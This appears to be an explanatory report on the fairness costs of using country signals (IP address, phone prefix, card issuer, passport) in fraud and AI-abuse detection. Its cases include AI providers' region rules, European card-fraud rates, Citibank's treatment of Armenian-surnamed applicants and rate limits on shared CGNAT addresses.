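# Fairness costs of country-level risk signals in AI abuse detection

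## How country enters a risk score, and how to count its errors

Online services that fight fraud and abuse often treat a person's country as evidence. Card companies check where a card was issued and where it is used, some websites block visitors from whole countries, and AI companies close accounts that seem to belong to people in places the company does not serve. A *country-level risk signal* is any fact that a service uses to place a user in a country (an internet address, a phone prefix, a card issuer, an identity document, a time zone) and then to judge how likely that user is to be abusive. Even in a country with a lot of abuse, most people commit none, so a service that acts on country alone acts mostly against people who did nothing wrong.

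Services wanted to know where their users were long before chatbots existed. *Internet Location Verification* (Abdou, 2015) lists several reasons: checking that a card payment comes from a plausible place, stopping password guessers who log in from somewhere the account holder has never been, complying with film licences and gambling laws, and keeping sensitive records inside a territory. Payment and login checks use location as evidence about a user's conduct, while licensing and gambling rules make it a condition of access, whatever the user intends. Arguments about fairness often go wrong by treating these two uses as the same.

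### What each signal measures

The internet (IP) address is the easiest signal to collect because every connection carries one. The service looks the address up in a commercial table that gives one location to each block of addresses. The "country" of an address can mean several things. MaxMind's *Country-level and city-level geolocation*, a help page from one of the vendors, distinguishes the country where the address is located, the country where the network is registered, and, for military bases abroad, the country that the base belongs to. MaxMind's *IP geolocation data* calls the method "inherently imprecise". Some MaxMind products give a confidence percentage for each country, which a service can use or ignore.

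In *Lost in the Prefix*, Nabi, Bliton and colleagues (2026) tested four such tables on 37,302 observations from 175 countries, using measurement probes and speed tests at schools with known coordinates. Each table put fewer than 1% of the observations in the wrong country. That rate is probably about right for someone on an ordinary home line. But the team had first removed addresses that appeared in more than one place, because these were likely to belong to VPNs (services that send a user's traffic through a server elsewhere) or to carrier-grade NAT (an internet provider's practice of putting many customers behind one public address). A user's country is most in doubt in those cases, so the error rate among the people a risk system flags could be a good deal higher.

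The tables were much less accurate on distance than on country. The median error was 3 to 16 km on fixed lines and 179 to 207 km on mobile networks, and more than half of the observations in Asia and Africa were off by over 100 km, compared with 9 to 20% in Europe. The country figure looks much better because most of these errors stay within one country, but two of the tables placed 167 satellite connections from Fiji in the United States.

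Travellers who use eSIMs can appear to be in the wrong country. An eSIM is a SIM card in software, which a tourist can buy online before a trip. In *eSIMplicity or eSIMplification?*, Motallebighomi, Veara and colleagues (2025) used plans from 25 providers while in the United States and looked up the IP address each plan produced. Ten of the 25 addresses were in other countries, including Poland, Denmark, Norway and Singapore, and two of the ten were in China. One of the Chinese addresses came with a plan from Holafly, an Irish company. This happens because of home-routed roaming, in which the phone connects to a local mast but its traffic travels back to the operator behind the plan, whose gateway assigns the address and passes the traffic on to the internet. A service that checks addresses would place the Holafly customer's phone in China, and the customer would have no reason to suspect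 it.

A VPN has the same effect on purpose, and Abdou already treated VPNs as a simple way to get around a lookup table. The VPN's server may also not be in the country shown in the VPN's menu. The data vendor IPinfo counted 38 countries that at least one VPN brand offered as a location but where IPinfo never found a measurable exit in its sample. An IP address shows only where traffic leaves some network for the open internet.

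A phone prefix shows which country's operator issued the number, and the opening digits of a card show which bank issued the card. Both show where a person once opened an account. People keep their numbers when they move, and many students and migrants also keep a bank at home. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, requires users to be physically in a country it serves and to have a phone number from one, according to its help page *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*. Someone who moves from an unserved country to a served one and keeps her old number doesn't qualify until she buys another. Many Chinese developers reach Claude with foreign numbers and foreign cards, according to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*.

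An identity document is harder to borrow, but a passport proves nationality, not residence. In October 2026 Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reported complaints from people who had lost their accounts after verifying with Russian documents, and Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) described a paying subscriber in New Zealand among them. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause, and Antipov's *Цифровое досье вместо паспорта. Как Claude может вычислять россиян* (2026), a Russian security news report, adds that the company has announced no ban based on citizenship alone. If citizenship did affect these decisions, the passport was used as a proxy for residence, and it indicated the wrong country for the New Zealand subscriber.

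Time zone and language are only device settings. The Decoder reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for a while checked whether users who connected through a proxy had their clocks set to Shanghai or Urumqi time. A visitor from China who never changed her laptop's clock would match. Language is an even weaker sign of country, since many people in Kazakhstan, Latvia and Israel speak Russian every day. Combining signals can also count the same evidence twice. When MaxMind can place an address in a country but no more precisely, it returns the country's default time zone, which adds nothing to the country guess.

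Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused companies that are more than 50% owned, directly or through other firms, by companies headquartered in places it does not serve, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*. This ownership test measures which state could put legal pressure on the customer, regardless of where its users are.

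A country guess is most likely to be wrong for migrants and frequent travellers. Suppose a Russian engineer emigrated to Portugal two years ago. Her passport is Russian, her laptop is set to Russian, and she still uses her old phone number. If she also still has a Russian card, four signals point to Russia and only her internet address points to Portugal. But those four signals share one cause, her past, so a score that counts them as independent will badly overstate the evidence for Russia. Adding more signals of this sort does not help such people.

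### Three uses of country

Having placed a user, a service can do quite different things with the result.

A detection system can use country as one input to a risk score. *Identity risk scoring*, a guide from the payments company Stripe, describes systems that weigh dozens of signals, including the device, the network's reputation, typing rhythm, the age of an email address and links to other accounts. Each signal is weak alone. A VPN user with a clean history and normal behaviour can pass, while one with robotic typing and a three-minute-old email address does not. Country can have a modest weight in such a score, so that good behaviour can outweigh it.

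A service can instead set a *lower threshold* for some countries. The threshold is the score above which the system blocks the user or demands a step-up check, which is extra proof such as a code or an identity document. A service might leave the score alone but ask for a passport at 40 points in one country and at 70 in another. This is close to giving country a heavy weight inside the score, because either way a person in the disfavoured country needs less suspicious behaviour to be blocked or checked. The main difference is that an auditor can find a threshold on a settings page more easily than a weight inside a trained model.

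A *region rule* bars people or companies in a listed place from using the service, however they behave. According to Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026), Anthropic's rule excludes people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered there, including their employees abroad, and companies controlled by people or organisations from there. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) justifies the part about company control by arguing that firms controlled by an authoritarian state may be legally required to share data with it or help its intelligence services. This argument does not rely on an abuse rate, so a low rate would not refute it. It also concerns firms, and its implications for a private person with a foreign passport are much less clear.

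A region rule bans use from certain countries, and the service uses other signals to infer where a user is. The typical error is getting that location wrong. When country instead feeds into a risk score or lowers the threshold for flagging, the service can locate a user correctly and still misjudge whether they are abusing it.

### What AI providers look for

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Their aim was distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of another. Providers forbid distillation at scale without permission. The laboratories gained access through resellers, proxy services that buy access using masses of fake accounts and sell it on. One such network ran over 20,000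 accounts at a time and mixed the distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Fake sign-ups often came through programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups. Providers also look for criminals who use the models for hacking, and Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* linked Anthropic's identity checks to growing abuse by cybercriminals.

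A provider in this position has understandable reasons to use country as a risk signal. All three laboratories come from a country that Anthropic does not serve, and country is available at sign-up, before the user has done anything. Distillation becomes visible only in bulk, when variations of a prompt that looks harmless on its own arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. A provider that waits for this behaviour lets some of the damage happen.

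By its own account, Anthropic identified the campaigns from accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised timing, correlated addresses, and request metadata that matched the public profiles of laboratory staff. This evidence links accounts to each other or to a particular organisation, which a country guess does not do. A professional reseller can also buy a foreign phone number, card and VPN exit as a routine business expense. The user who exposed the time-zone check in Claude Code argued that skilled attackers could easily bypass it, and Anthropic, whose staff called it an experiment against resellers and distillation, was rolling it back by July 2026, as Semafor's *Anthropic rolls back China tracking code* (2026) reported. Such a check probably catches a disproportionate number of people who were not trying to hide.

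### Counting the errors

Three quantities can describe most of these mistakes. The *base rate* is the share of users in a group who are abusive. The *false positive rate* is the share of legitimate users in the group (those the service permits and who are not abusing it) whom the system wrongly flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged users who are abusive. People often quote the false positive rate when they mean precision, or the reverse, but a system can do well on one and badly on the other.

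In an invented example, a service has a million accounts in two countries, A and B, and a behavioural signal that ignores country. The signal flags 90% of abusers and 2% of legitimate users in both places.

| Invented figures | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Abusive accounts (base rate) | 9,000 (1%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| Legitimate accounts | 891,000 | 95,000 |
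| Abusers flagged (90%) | 8,100 | 4,500 |
| Legitimate users flagged (2%) | 17,820 | 1,900 |
| Precision of the flag | 31% | 70% |

If the service simply blocks country B, it stops 5,000 abusers, a little over a third of the total, and shuts out 95,000 legitimate users. The precision of the block is 5%, even though B's base rate is five times A's, because when a service blocks everyone in a country, the share of blocked people who are abusive is the country's base rate. Using the behavioural flag in both countries does better on both counts, stopping 12,600 abusers and wrongly flagging 19,720 legitimate users.

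The flag's precision differs so much between A and B because of the base rates alone. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the share of abusers caught and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,r}{b\,r + (1-b)\,f}$$

With *r* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.02, the share of flagged users who are abusive is 0.009 / 0.0288, or about 31%, in country A, where the base rate is 1%, and about 70% in country B, where it is 5%. Someone who sees only flagged cases will conclude that the flag works better in B, and may start to trust it more there, although legitimate users have the same 2% chance of being flagged in both countries.

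Country does help predict abuse here. Being in B rather than A multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while the behavioural flag multiplies them by 45. A score that used both would rank users better than the flag alone, but it would treat people with identical behaviour differently depending on their country. Lowering the threshold in B would catch more of B's abusers but also flag more of its innocent users.

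All this assumes that the service knows its base rates, which it usually has to estimate from the abusers it has already caught. Those estimates depend on where it looked. Suppose the true abuse rate is 1% in both countries, but investigators check every account in B and only a fifth of those in A. They would record 1% in B and 0.2% in A, a fivefold gap caused entirely by the difference in checking. Abusers who buy foreign phone numbers also get counted in the wrong country, which inflates the rates for countries that resellers like to imitate.

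Rare abuse also makes unequal error rates easy to miss. If a model wrongly flags 0.2% of legitimate people in one group and 0.1% in another, the gap is only a tenth of a percentage point, but people in the first group are wrongly flagged twice as often. *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models* (Kamalaruban, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a study of card fraud, therefore divides each gap by the larger of the two rates, which would turn this one into 50%. Several significant disparities went unnoticed without that step. Deleting the sensitive attribute, in this case gender, did not remove the bias, probably because other inputs were correlated with it. The study used synthetic data and compared men with women, so its results don't indicate how large the gaps between countries are. Deleting a country field is likely to fail for the same reason, though, because a model can still learn from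 phone prefixes and time zones.

It also matters whether errors are counted per transaction or per person. Kamalaruban and colleagues point out that errors on single transactions add up for the person making the transactions. If a service checks someone thirty times, and each check has an independent 2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 45%. Probably the errors are not independent, and the emigrant with the old phone number gets most of them.

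A region rule distorts the error count in a different way. Once the service bars country B, the 95,000 legitimate users there no longer count as legitimate, because they are no longer permitted users, so they drop out of the false positive rate. The rule can then look almost free of error, since its only false positives are people outside B whom the service has wrongly placed there. That count is useful because those people did not break even the region rule, but it should be reported alongside the 95,000, not instead of them.

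### What a wrong flag costs

With each false positive, a business loses a customer. Stripe warns that blocking 95% of fraud but rejecting 3% of legitimate users might do more harm than good, depending on the business. On the invented service above, 3% of legitimate users would be nearly 30,000 people.

For the affected user, the most obvious harm is losing access. In *None-US Claude users*, an unverified forum post of June 2026, Amir6 describes waking up to an email suspending an account more than two years old over "suspicious signals" about the supported-country policy. Anthropic refunded the month's fee and the unused credits, but the user had been relying on the tool for business and research. The sums involved can be considerable. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) mentions a user who had paid $200 a month for over a year.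 Users may be able to keep their past work. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, people with personal accounts banned under its usage policy can still log in to export their data.

Innocent users also lose time retaking photographs of documents, filling in appeal forms and waiting. A step-up check is less harsh than a block, but it reduces the user's privacy. Anthropic's *Identity verification* explains that an outside company, Persona, collects and holds the user's identity document and selfie, and that Anthropic can look at them when it reviews an appeal. Innocent users hand over their own personal data, which an abuser with a stolen passport avoids doing.

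The lack of an explanation makes the other fairness costs worse. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists four general reasons an account may be banned after a check, including that it was created from an unsupported location. A user who could prove where she lives needs to know that location was the problem, and ideally whether her address, phone or passport counted against her. This information should exist, since Stripe advises buyers to choose systems that can report which signals led to a decision, but the service may not share it with her.

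A service can easily measure days of lost access, money refunded or kept, the number of attempts at a check, and the wait for a reply. Loss of privacy is harder to measure. The number of people who abandon a check at the passport stage is a rough substitute, but it includes both abusers and people who are merely careful with their documents. The false positive rate may be the hardest to measure, because a blocked account produces no further behaviour that could show the block was a mistake. One way round this is what Stripe calls shadow mode, in which the system scores everyone but acts on no one until the service has compared the scores with known outcomes. Appeals also reveal some mistaken blocks, but they miss people who give up without appealing.

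## Card payments: cross-border fraud rates and Citibank's treatment of Armenian applicants

Card payments offer the best statistical case for treating country as evidence of fraud, because European banks have to report fraud to their regulators and separate domestic payments from foreign ones. The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (2025), by the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, contains their newest joint figures, which run to the end of 2024 and cover the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Fraud on the area's cards totaled €1.3 billion in 2024, or 0.033% of the total spent on them. When the recipient's payment provider was outside the area, the fraud rate was 17 times the domestic rate. For comparison, the rate for remote payments (mostly online) was 13 times the rate for payments made in person.

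### How much of the riskier spending is honest

A ratio of 17 doesn't show how many of the foreign payments were fraudulent. The EBA and ECB give no rate for them in the text, but their other figures imply one. Around 70% of card fraud was cross-border, which leaves about 30% for domestic payments, and domestic payments made up somewhere between 73% and 82% of spending. Taking 75%:

$$\text{domestic rate} \approx \frac{0.30 \times 0.033\%}{0.75} \approx 0.013\%$$

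$$\text{rate outside the EEA} \approx 17 \times 0.013\% \approx 0.22\%$$

The other values in that range give rates between 0.20% and 0.23%. So banks and customers noticed no fraud in about 99.8% of the money that Europeans spent by card outside the EEA.

| Card payments in 2024 | Fraud, share of value | Honest, share of value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.033% | 99.97% |
| In person | 0.007% | 99.99% |
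| Remote | 0.091% | 99.91% |
| Domestic (estimate) | 0.013% | 99.99% |
| Provider outside the EEA (estimate) | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The honest share would probably be even higher by number of payments than by value, since the average fraudulent card payment was about €76 and the average payment was about €36.

A bank that refused every card payment to a provider outside the EEA would have stopped about 30% of card fraud by value, some €390 million. It would also have blocked roughly €175 billion of legitimate spending, so the rule's precision would have been about 0.2%. A 17-fold difference in risk justifies checking a payment more closely, but not refusing it without other evidence.

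Part of the difference comes from missing authentication checks. Inside the EEA, the law requires strong customer authentication, which means two independent proofs, such as a password and a code on the payer's phone, unless an exemption applies. The EBA (2025), which published the figures, noted that the law outside the EEA does not require this and that businesses often don't do it. Among payments to providers outside the EEA, the fraud rate by value was three times as high without strong authentication as with it. A bank can see whether a payment had the check, so to that extent it doesn't need country as a stand-in.

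Authentication can't fully explain the difference, though, because fraud was also substantially higher outside the EEA for payments with strong authentication. The comparison is also observational. Bank transfers with strong authentication had more fraud than those without it, probably because banks ask for it when a transfer already looks risky.

The ratio also depends on how safe domestic payments are, and a very low domestic fraud rate can make it large. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reported a finding by the island's central bank that card fraud was about 24 times more likely across borders than at home, a higher ratio than the European one. Yet the EBA and ECB put fraud on Cypriot cards at 0.015% of spending in 2024, less than half the European average.

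In the European figures, "foreign" describes where the recipient's provider is in relation to the card, not the nationality of the person paying. The EBA and ECB also looked only at European cards, leaving out foreign cards used in European shops partly because the data were worse. The figures therefore don't help a shop in Lyon decide whether to accept a Brazilian card, and anyone who cites the 17 figure as a fact about foreigners has misread it. The country tables are also a poor basis for judging people by nationality. Fraud made up 0.057% of spending on French cards and 0.013% on Polish ones, so a bank that relied on national averages would treat the French as more than four times as suspect as the Poles, although 99.94% of French card spending was legitimate.

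### Citibank's surname rule

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found in its *Consent Order* (2023) that Citibank staff judged card applicants by whether they seemed to be of Armenian descent. Employees who manually reviewed applications treated a surname ending in -ian or -yan as a sign of fraud risk, especially together with an address in or around Glendale, California. The findings cover at least 2015 to 2021 and concern the unit that runs store cards for companies such as Home Depot and Best Buy. Citibank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

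Staff expected these applicants to "bust out", their term for running up large charges and then leaving the country or otherwise not paying. Some spoke of the "Southern California Armenian Mafia". Reviewers refused applications or approved them on worse terms, demanded proof of income or assets, put holds on accounts, and referred people to fraud units that could freeze or close an account. The bank also took action against employees who let such applications through, which could affect their ratings, pay and authority to approve later ones, so even a reviewer with no opinion about Armenians had a financial reason to turn them down.

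The CFPB estimated that about 15% of all Armenian Americans live in Glendale, so a Glendale address mainly confirmed the guess about ancestry that the surname had already prompted. Neither clue is related to how a person handles credit, and an applicant whose family left Armenia a century ago would match both criteria as well as a recent arrival.

Supervisors and trainers told staff not to discuss the practice in writing or on recorded phone lines, but some did. In 2016 an employee who wanted to refuse someone over a "YAN" surname asked a colleague for reasons to use, and recorded the refusal as possible credit abuse. In 2018 another wrote to a manager for advice, because staff couldn't tell customers that the reason was Glendale. US law requires a lender to give the specific reasons for a refusal, but Citibank gave these applicants invented ones. An applicant who received a letter with a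 false reason might have spent weeks looking for a nonexistent error in her credit record.

Besides the messages, the CFPB relied on regression analysis, which compares applicants who are alike in other respects. Citibank refused people with these surnames more often than similar applicants, by a margin too large to be due to chance. The CFPB did not publish the size of the gap, the number of people refused or the fraud rate among Armenian applicants, so nobody can calculate a false positive rate from the order.

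The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from discriminating by national origin in any aspect of a credit transaction, which the CFPB defines to include information requirements and investigation procedures. Asking an applicant for extra documents because of national origin can therefore break the law even if the applicant gets the card, although such checks are commonly seen as the gentle option. Even if Citibank had had an accurate statistic about Armenian fraud, it would probably not have helped the bank. The Act's duty to give reasons is narrower and excludes most refusals to authorise a purchase at the till, so a traveller whose card is declined abroad usually has no right to an explanation under it.

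Citibank said its attempt to stop an Armenian fraud ring had gone wrong, Compliance Week reported, and it apologised to applicants it had wrongly assessed. There may well have been a ring, and the CFPB itself told the bank to exclude people with documented fraud from the compensation. But members of a ring have more in common than the ending of their surnames. The kind of evidence Anthropic described in its distillation cases, such as shared payment methods and synchronised timing, could have pointed to them without affecting everyone with an Armenian surname.

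The order required $1.4 million in compensation and a $24.5 million penalty. It also required Citibank, for five years, to test its manual decisions for discrimination annually, monitor staff messages and train reviewers. On 16 October 2025, the CFPB ended the order about three years early and waived any alleged noncompliance, noting that Citibank had paid and had taken steps to prevent future violations (*Order Terminating the Consent Order*, 2025). The western branch of the Armenian National Committee of America condemned the decision (ANCA-WR, 2025), and members of Congress demanded a justification (Office of Senator Schiff, *Letter to CFPB on Citi Discrimination*, 2026). The bureau withdrew none of its findings, but the order's annual testing requirement no longer applies.

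### Models that penalise a region

Citibank's reviewers applied their rule intentionally, but a machine-learning model can produce a similar result without anyone intending it. In US credit law, such cases fall under disparate impact, in which a neutral-looking practice burdens one group more than others. On 1 December 2026, the ABA Banking Journal reported that the American Bankers Association had filed a brief supporting a CFPB rule on disparate impact under the equal-credit act. The association has consistently opposed broad readings of this liability, so the rule presumably narrows it. That could matter a good deal for scoring models, though it would make little difference to a case of intentional discrimination like Citibank's.

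Moritz and Kennedy (2025), in *Operationalizing Critical Data Approaches in Fraud Detection in Latin America*, interviewed 18 people who work on fraud products. Mastercard sponsored the research, Moritz was on a placement there, and Kennedy works there. After ten pilot conversations they chose two products, then held interviews of about an hour, based on ten questions, and sorted the transcripts by recurring themes. Product A checks identities using device, personal, behavioural and payment data, and Product B scores card transactions as they happen. The company had designed and trained both mainly on North American patterns.

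One interviewee said that Product A raised the risk score of Brazilian IP addresses because fraud is higher in Brazil, even when a user had connected from the same address many times. The interviewee explained that the company builds only global models, not regional ones. At the Latin American launch, the model marked nearly all of the region's IP addresses as high-risk, an error the company quickly fixed.

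The launch fault was clearly a mistake, but the Brazilian penalty is harder to judge. If fraud is more common on Brazilian addresses, the penalty involves the same trade-off as a lower threshold in the invented country B, one instance of a general conflict between fairness measures. Still, a long, clean history from one address should count for more than the country's average fraud rate, and according to the interviewee, that history did not cancel the penalty.

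Other problems came from gaps in the data. The company had collected it mainly from richer, more digital customers, so the smallest Brazilian businesses and people without bank accounts barely appeared. A client in Fortaleza, in north-east Brazil, served very poor customers who often had no regular email address, changed SIM cards all the time, and had their names misspelled in other records. The product could find only about 5% of them. Such people look a lot like fraudsters to a model that treats a stable phone number and address as signs of honesty. The product's accuracy figures looked good, but clients complained that it didn't work in Brazil. Those clients supplied little data on which payments had turned out to be fraud, so the company had few ways to find its regional errors.

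All of this testimony comes from the staff of one company, and a payments company paid for the research. Moritz and Kennedy didn't interview anyone the products had wrongly refused or measure error rates. Their study gives unusually direct evidence of how a country penalty gets into a score, but it can't show how many people the penalty hurts.

Kamalaruban and colleagues measured differences in error rates between men and women, using synthetic data. They grouped their measures by what goes wrong for the customer, which was either a false alarm, as in the false positive rate, or missed fraud, counted by number or by value. They found significant bias of both kinds, so a group can suffer from too few alarms as well as too many. In payments, a decline often protects an honest cardholder. According to the EBA and ECB, cardholders bear well over half of card fraud losses in countries such as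 Hungary and Slovenia, while payment providers bear over 80% in Ireland. A cautious bank therefore protects a Hungarian customer more than an Irish one. Citibank's extra suspicion of Armenian applicants gave them no such protection.

Auditing by nationality is difficult because banks often don't record their customers' ethnicity. Kamalaruban and colleagues mention inferring race or national origin from surname and location as one technique. The CFPB did essentially this when it tested for discrimination at Citibank, using surnames ending in -ian or -yan and addresses in Glendale, the same clues Citibank staff had used to discriminate against Armenian applicants.

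### Wrongful declines, and who pays for fraud

None of these studies measures how often banks or shops wrongly decline payments by the country of the card. The EBA and ECB counted fraud in completed payments and published nothing on declined ones. The 99.8% figure has the same gap, because it covers only spending that had already passed the banks' filters. If banks decline many suspicious foreign payments, the fraud rate is higher among attempted payments than among completed ones. A proper estimate of wrongful declines would need a random sample of suspicious payments that the bank let through anyway, or a follow-up with the cardholders it refused.

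Vendors' totals are a weak substitute. Moritz and Kennedy repeat a Mastercard estimate that Latin American online shops lose 20% of their revenue to fraud and that 3.7% of their orders are fraudulent. Mastercard sells fraud prevention, and the two numbers are hard to reconcile because fraudulent orders would have to be at least five times as large as honest ones, unless the 20% includes indirect costs. Even at a 3.7% fraud rate, about 96 of every 100 orders would be honest.

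Merchants reply that they bear the loss. When a cardholder disputes an online purchase, the bank can reverse the payment, and a shop that has already sent the goods may lose both the goods and the money. The European figures support this only in part. Cardholders bore 38% of card fraud losses in 2024, their own payment providers about a third, and "others" a little over a quarter. The figures don't list merchants separately, so any share they bear is probably among the "others". Payment providers reported these losses, so the figures may leave out a shop's lost stock and dispute fees.

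Suppose the merchant does bear everything. If *m* is its profit on an honest sale and *c* the cost of a fraudulent one, both as a share of the price, refusing a group of customers pays only when the group's fraud rate exceeds

$$p^{*} = \frac{m}{m + c}$$

Moritz and Kennedy cite a 2021 figure from another vendor, LexisNexis, that each fraud costs 3.68 times the value lost, once fees, penalties and labour are included. With *c* = 3.68, the break-even rate is about 2.6% at a 10% margin and about 0.5% at a 2% margin. The 0.2% estimate for European cards outside the EEA is below both, so refusing all such payments would lose the merchant money even on a vendor's cost figure. Mastercard's 3.7% is above both, so a shop that trusted this figure would expect to profit from refusing all Latin American orders. It would turn away about 96 honest customers for every 4 fraudsters, counting only the lost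 margin on each honest customer.

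## Shared internet addresses and websites that block whole countries

Many websites are harder to use for people in poorer countries even though their owners never chose to treat countries differently, as a shop does when it refuses every Latin American order. The owners limit or block individual internet addresses, assuming that each address represents one household. That assumption fails much more often in Nigeria than in Canada.

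### Why hundreds of people share one address

IPv4, the older version of the internet's addressing system, uses 32-digit binary numbers, so only about 4.3 billion addresses can exist. Organisations in North America and Europe took the largest blocks decades ago. By the early 2010s the regional registries that hand out addresses had used up their spare ones, while much of Africa and South Asia was still coming online. The newer version, IPv6, has plenty of addresses, but networks have been slow to adopt it.

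Internet providers filled the gap with carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT), which extends what a home router does. Each phone and laptop in a home has a private address, and the router replaces it with the household's one public address when traffic leaves. Under CGNAT, the provider repeats the swap inside its own network, so hundreds or even thousands of customers share a single public address. To a website, they look like one very busy visitor. Unlike VPN users, who usually know that they share an address with strangers, CGNAT customers didn't choose to share one and mostly don't know that they do.

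Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, measured how common this is, using the logs of a content delivery network (a company that serves websites from machines close to their visitors). The combined traffic of many households rises and falls more smoothly over the day than one household's traffic does, so they looked for addresses whose hourly requests followed a strong 24-hour cycle that three sine waves could reproduce closely. When they added up the traffic of real single-household addresses, the total began to pass this test at between 45 and 160 households. An address that passes therefore probably has at least 50 to 100 subscribers behind it.

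The test identified only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses as shared, but these sent 41% of all IPv4 requests. Among ordinary internet providers, shared addresses carried 54% of the traffic in Asia, 51% in Africa and 50% in South America, compared with 29% in North America and 23% in Europe. They carried 83% of all IPv4 traffic in Nigeria, nearly all of it from mobile networks, and 97% in Somalia. IPv6 helps few Africans avoid shared addresses, since less than a fifth of the continent's shared traffic came from customers who also had an IPv6 connection. The test errs towards missing shared addresses, so the true shares are probably higher. Worldwide, the proportion of IPv4 traffic from shared addresses grew from 36% in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

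### Cloudflare's study of rate limits

Cloudflare sells many websites protection against attacks, and its machines sit between those sites and their visitors. In October 2025, Cloudflare researchers Giotsas and Fayed investigated whether people behind CGNAT get worse treatment (*One IP address, many users*). They first had to identify the CGNAT addresses, because nothing in a web request reveals them.

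The researchers used three kinds of public evidence. First, they ran traceroutes, tests that list the machines a message passes through, from more than 9,000 probes around the world. If an address from the range set aside for CGNAT appears between the home router and the public internet, the provider is almost certainly using CGNAT. Second, they searched for address names containing "cgnat", "cgn" or "lsn", since network operators tend to give their addresses descriptive names. Third, they looked for hints in registration records. Because operators often forget to update names and records, the researchers checked customer and market reports to confirm that the providers used CGNAT. For comparison, they also collected VPN addresses, partly by subscribing to VPN services and seeing which addresses they got.

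*An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of slides that Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues had shown at a workshop that July, gives the exact counts: 215,770 CGNAT addresses in 1,496 networks, 179,448 addresses of VPNs and other proxies, and 878,560 that were not shared on a large scale. The team trained a classifier on 70% of these to recognise shared addresses from their traffic. The variety of the traffic was a better clue than its volume, because hundreds of people behind one address use many kinds of browser and visit many unrelated sites, while a scanning program may send just as many requests that all look alike. The classifier also took into account the 256 neighbouring addresses, because providers use CGNAT addresses in large blocks and VPN addresses are more scattered.

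On the remaining 30%, the classifier was right 98% of the time. Always answering "not shared" would have been right about 69% of the time, so the result is good but less impressive than it sounds. On separate data from a mobile provider and a set of proxies, the classifier was right 96% of the time. Most of its mistakes were VPN addresses misclassified as CGNAT. The training labels came from networks that reveal their CGNAT in some way, and networks that hide it may behave differently, which is harder to check.

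The researchers then compared how much automated traffic came from each kind of address and how often each kind hit a rate limit. A rate limit is a rule that refuses requests from an address once it has sent more than a set number in a given time.

| | CGNAT addresses | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Bot rate, median | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Bot rate, mean | 7% | 13.1% |
| Requests sent (relative) | 16 | 1 |
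| How often rate-limited (relative) | 3 | 1 |

The bot rate is the share of an address's requests that Cloudflare's scoring system attributes to automated programs. The median bot rate is almost the same for CGNAT addresses and other addresses. The mean is higher for other addresses because some of them send only bot traffic, whereas an address shared by hundreds of people rarely has a bot rate above 15%. The scoring therefore showed no sign of bias against CGNAT users, and if anything their traffic looked more human, but their addresses hit rate limits three times as often as other addresses.

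Giotsas and Fayed think the likely cause is the rate-limiting rules that Cloudflare's customers, the website owners, write. This is plausible. Suppose a site allows each address 100 requests a minute and an active visitor makes ten. A family of four browsing at once would make 40, but twelve strangers behind one CGNAT address would make 120, and the site would begin to refuse them. Some would then reload the page, adding to the count.

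Shared addresses probably do send more abuse in absolute terms. With sixteen times the requests and a 7% bot rate, a shared address sends roughly eight or nine times as many bot requests as an ordinary one. But by the same rough calculation, it also sends nearly 1,500 human requests for every 112 bot requests, so a site that limits the address because of its bot traffic also stops human requests. In 2015 Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, warned that blocking one CGNAT address over spam could affect a provider's entire subscriber base.

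The threefold gap is measured per address, so it understates the number of people affected. Suppose a site limits 1% of ordinary addresses and 3% of shared (CGNAT) addresses on a given day, with two people behind each ordinary address and 200 behind each shared one. A person on a shared address is then three times as likely to be limited, and each mistaken limit affects 100 times as many people.

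The site owner sets one limit for the whole world, and it falls hardest on Africa and on Central and South-East Asia because CGNAT addresses make up the largest share of addresses there. Giotsas and Fayed also found more kinds of browser per address in Africa than elsewhere, which suggests that more people share each address. In US credit law this would be a disparate impact. Such a system has no country field for auditors to find or for the owner to delete.

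How much this harms people is much less certain. Cloudflare was studying its own network and product, and it has a commercial interest in finding that its bot scores are fair and that its customers' settings are to blame. Its evidence that CGNAT users were mostly innocent also came from those scores. The researchers published no rate-limiting figures by country, so the regional harm is inferred from where CGNAT is common. They also didn't report what share of legitimate requests the limits refused. Hsu and colleagues, several of whom work for Akamai, a competitor, independently confirm that address sharing is concentrated in poorer regions, but they didn't measure rate limits. I trust the direction of the threefold gap more than its exact size.

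Miller's personal blog post *IPv4 exhaustion is now a UX problem* gives a first-hand account that fits the pattern, describing browsing from behind CGNAT as a stream of picture puzzles, rate limits and bans for "abuse". One puzzle required to join a chat server was itself rate-limited for about four hours. Site owners could set higher limits for shared addresses if they could recognise them, and Cloudflare built its classifier for this purpose.

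### Refusing a country to stop fraud or save money

Other site owners explicitly block visitors by country. Afroz, Tschantz and colleagues (2018) studied this in *Exploring Server-side Blocking of Regions* after a colleague staying in Ghana found that she could not open an American furniture shop's website. PayPal also asked her to complete a security check that required a code from her phone, which was in the United States.

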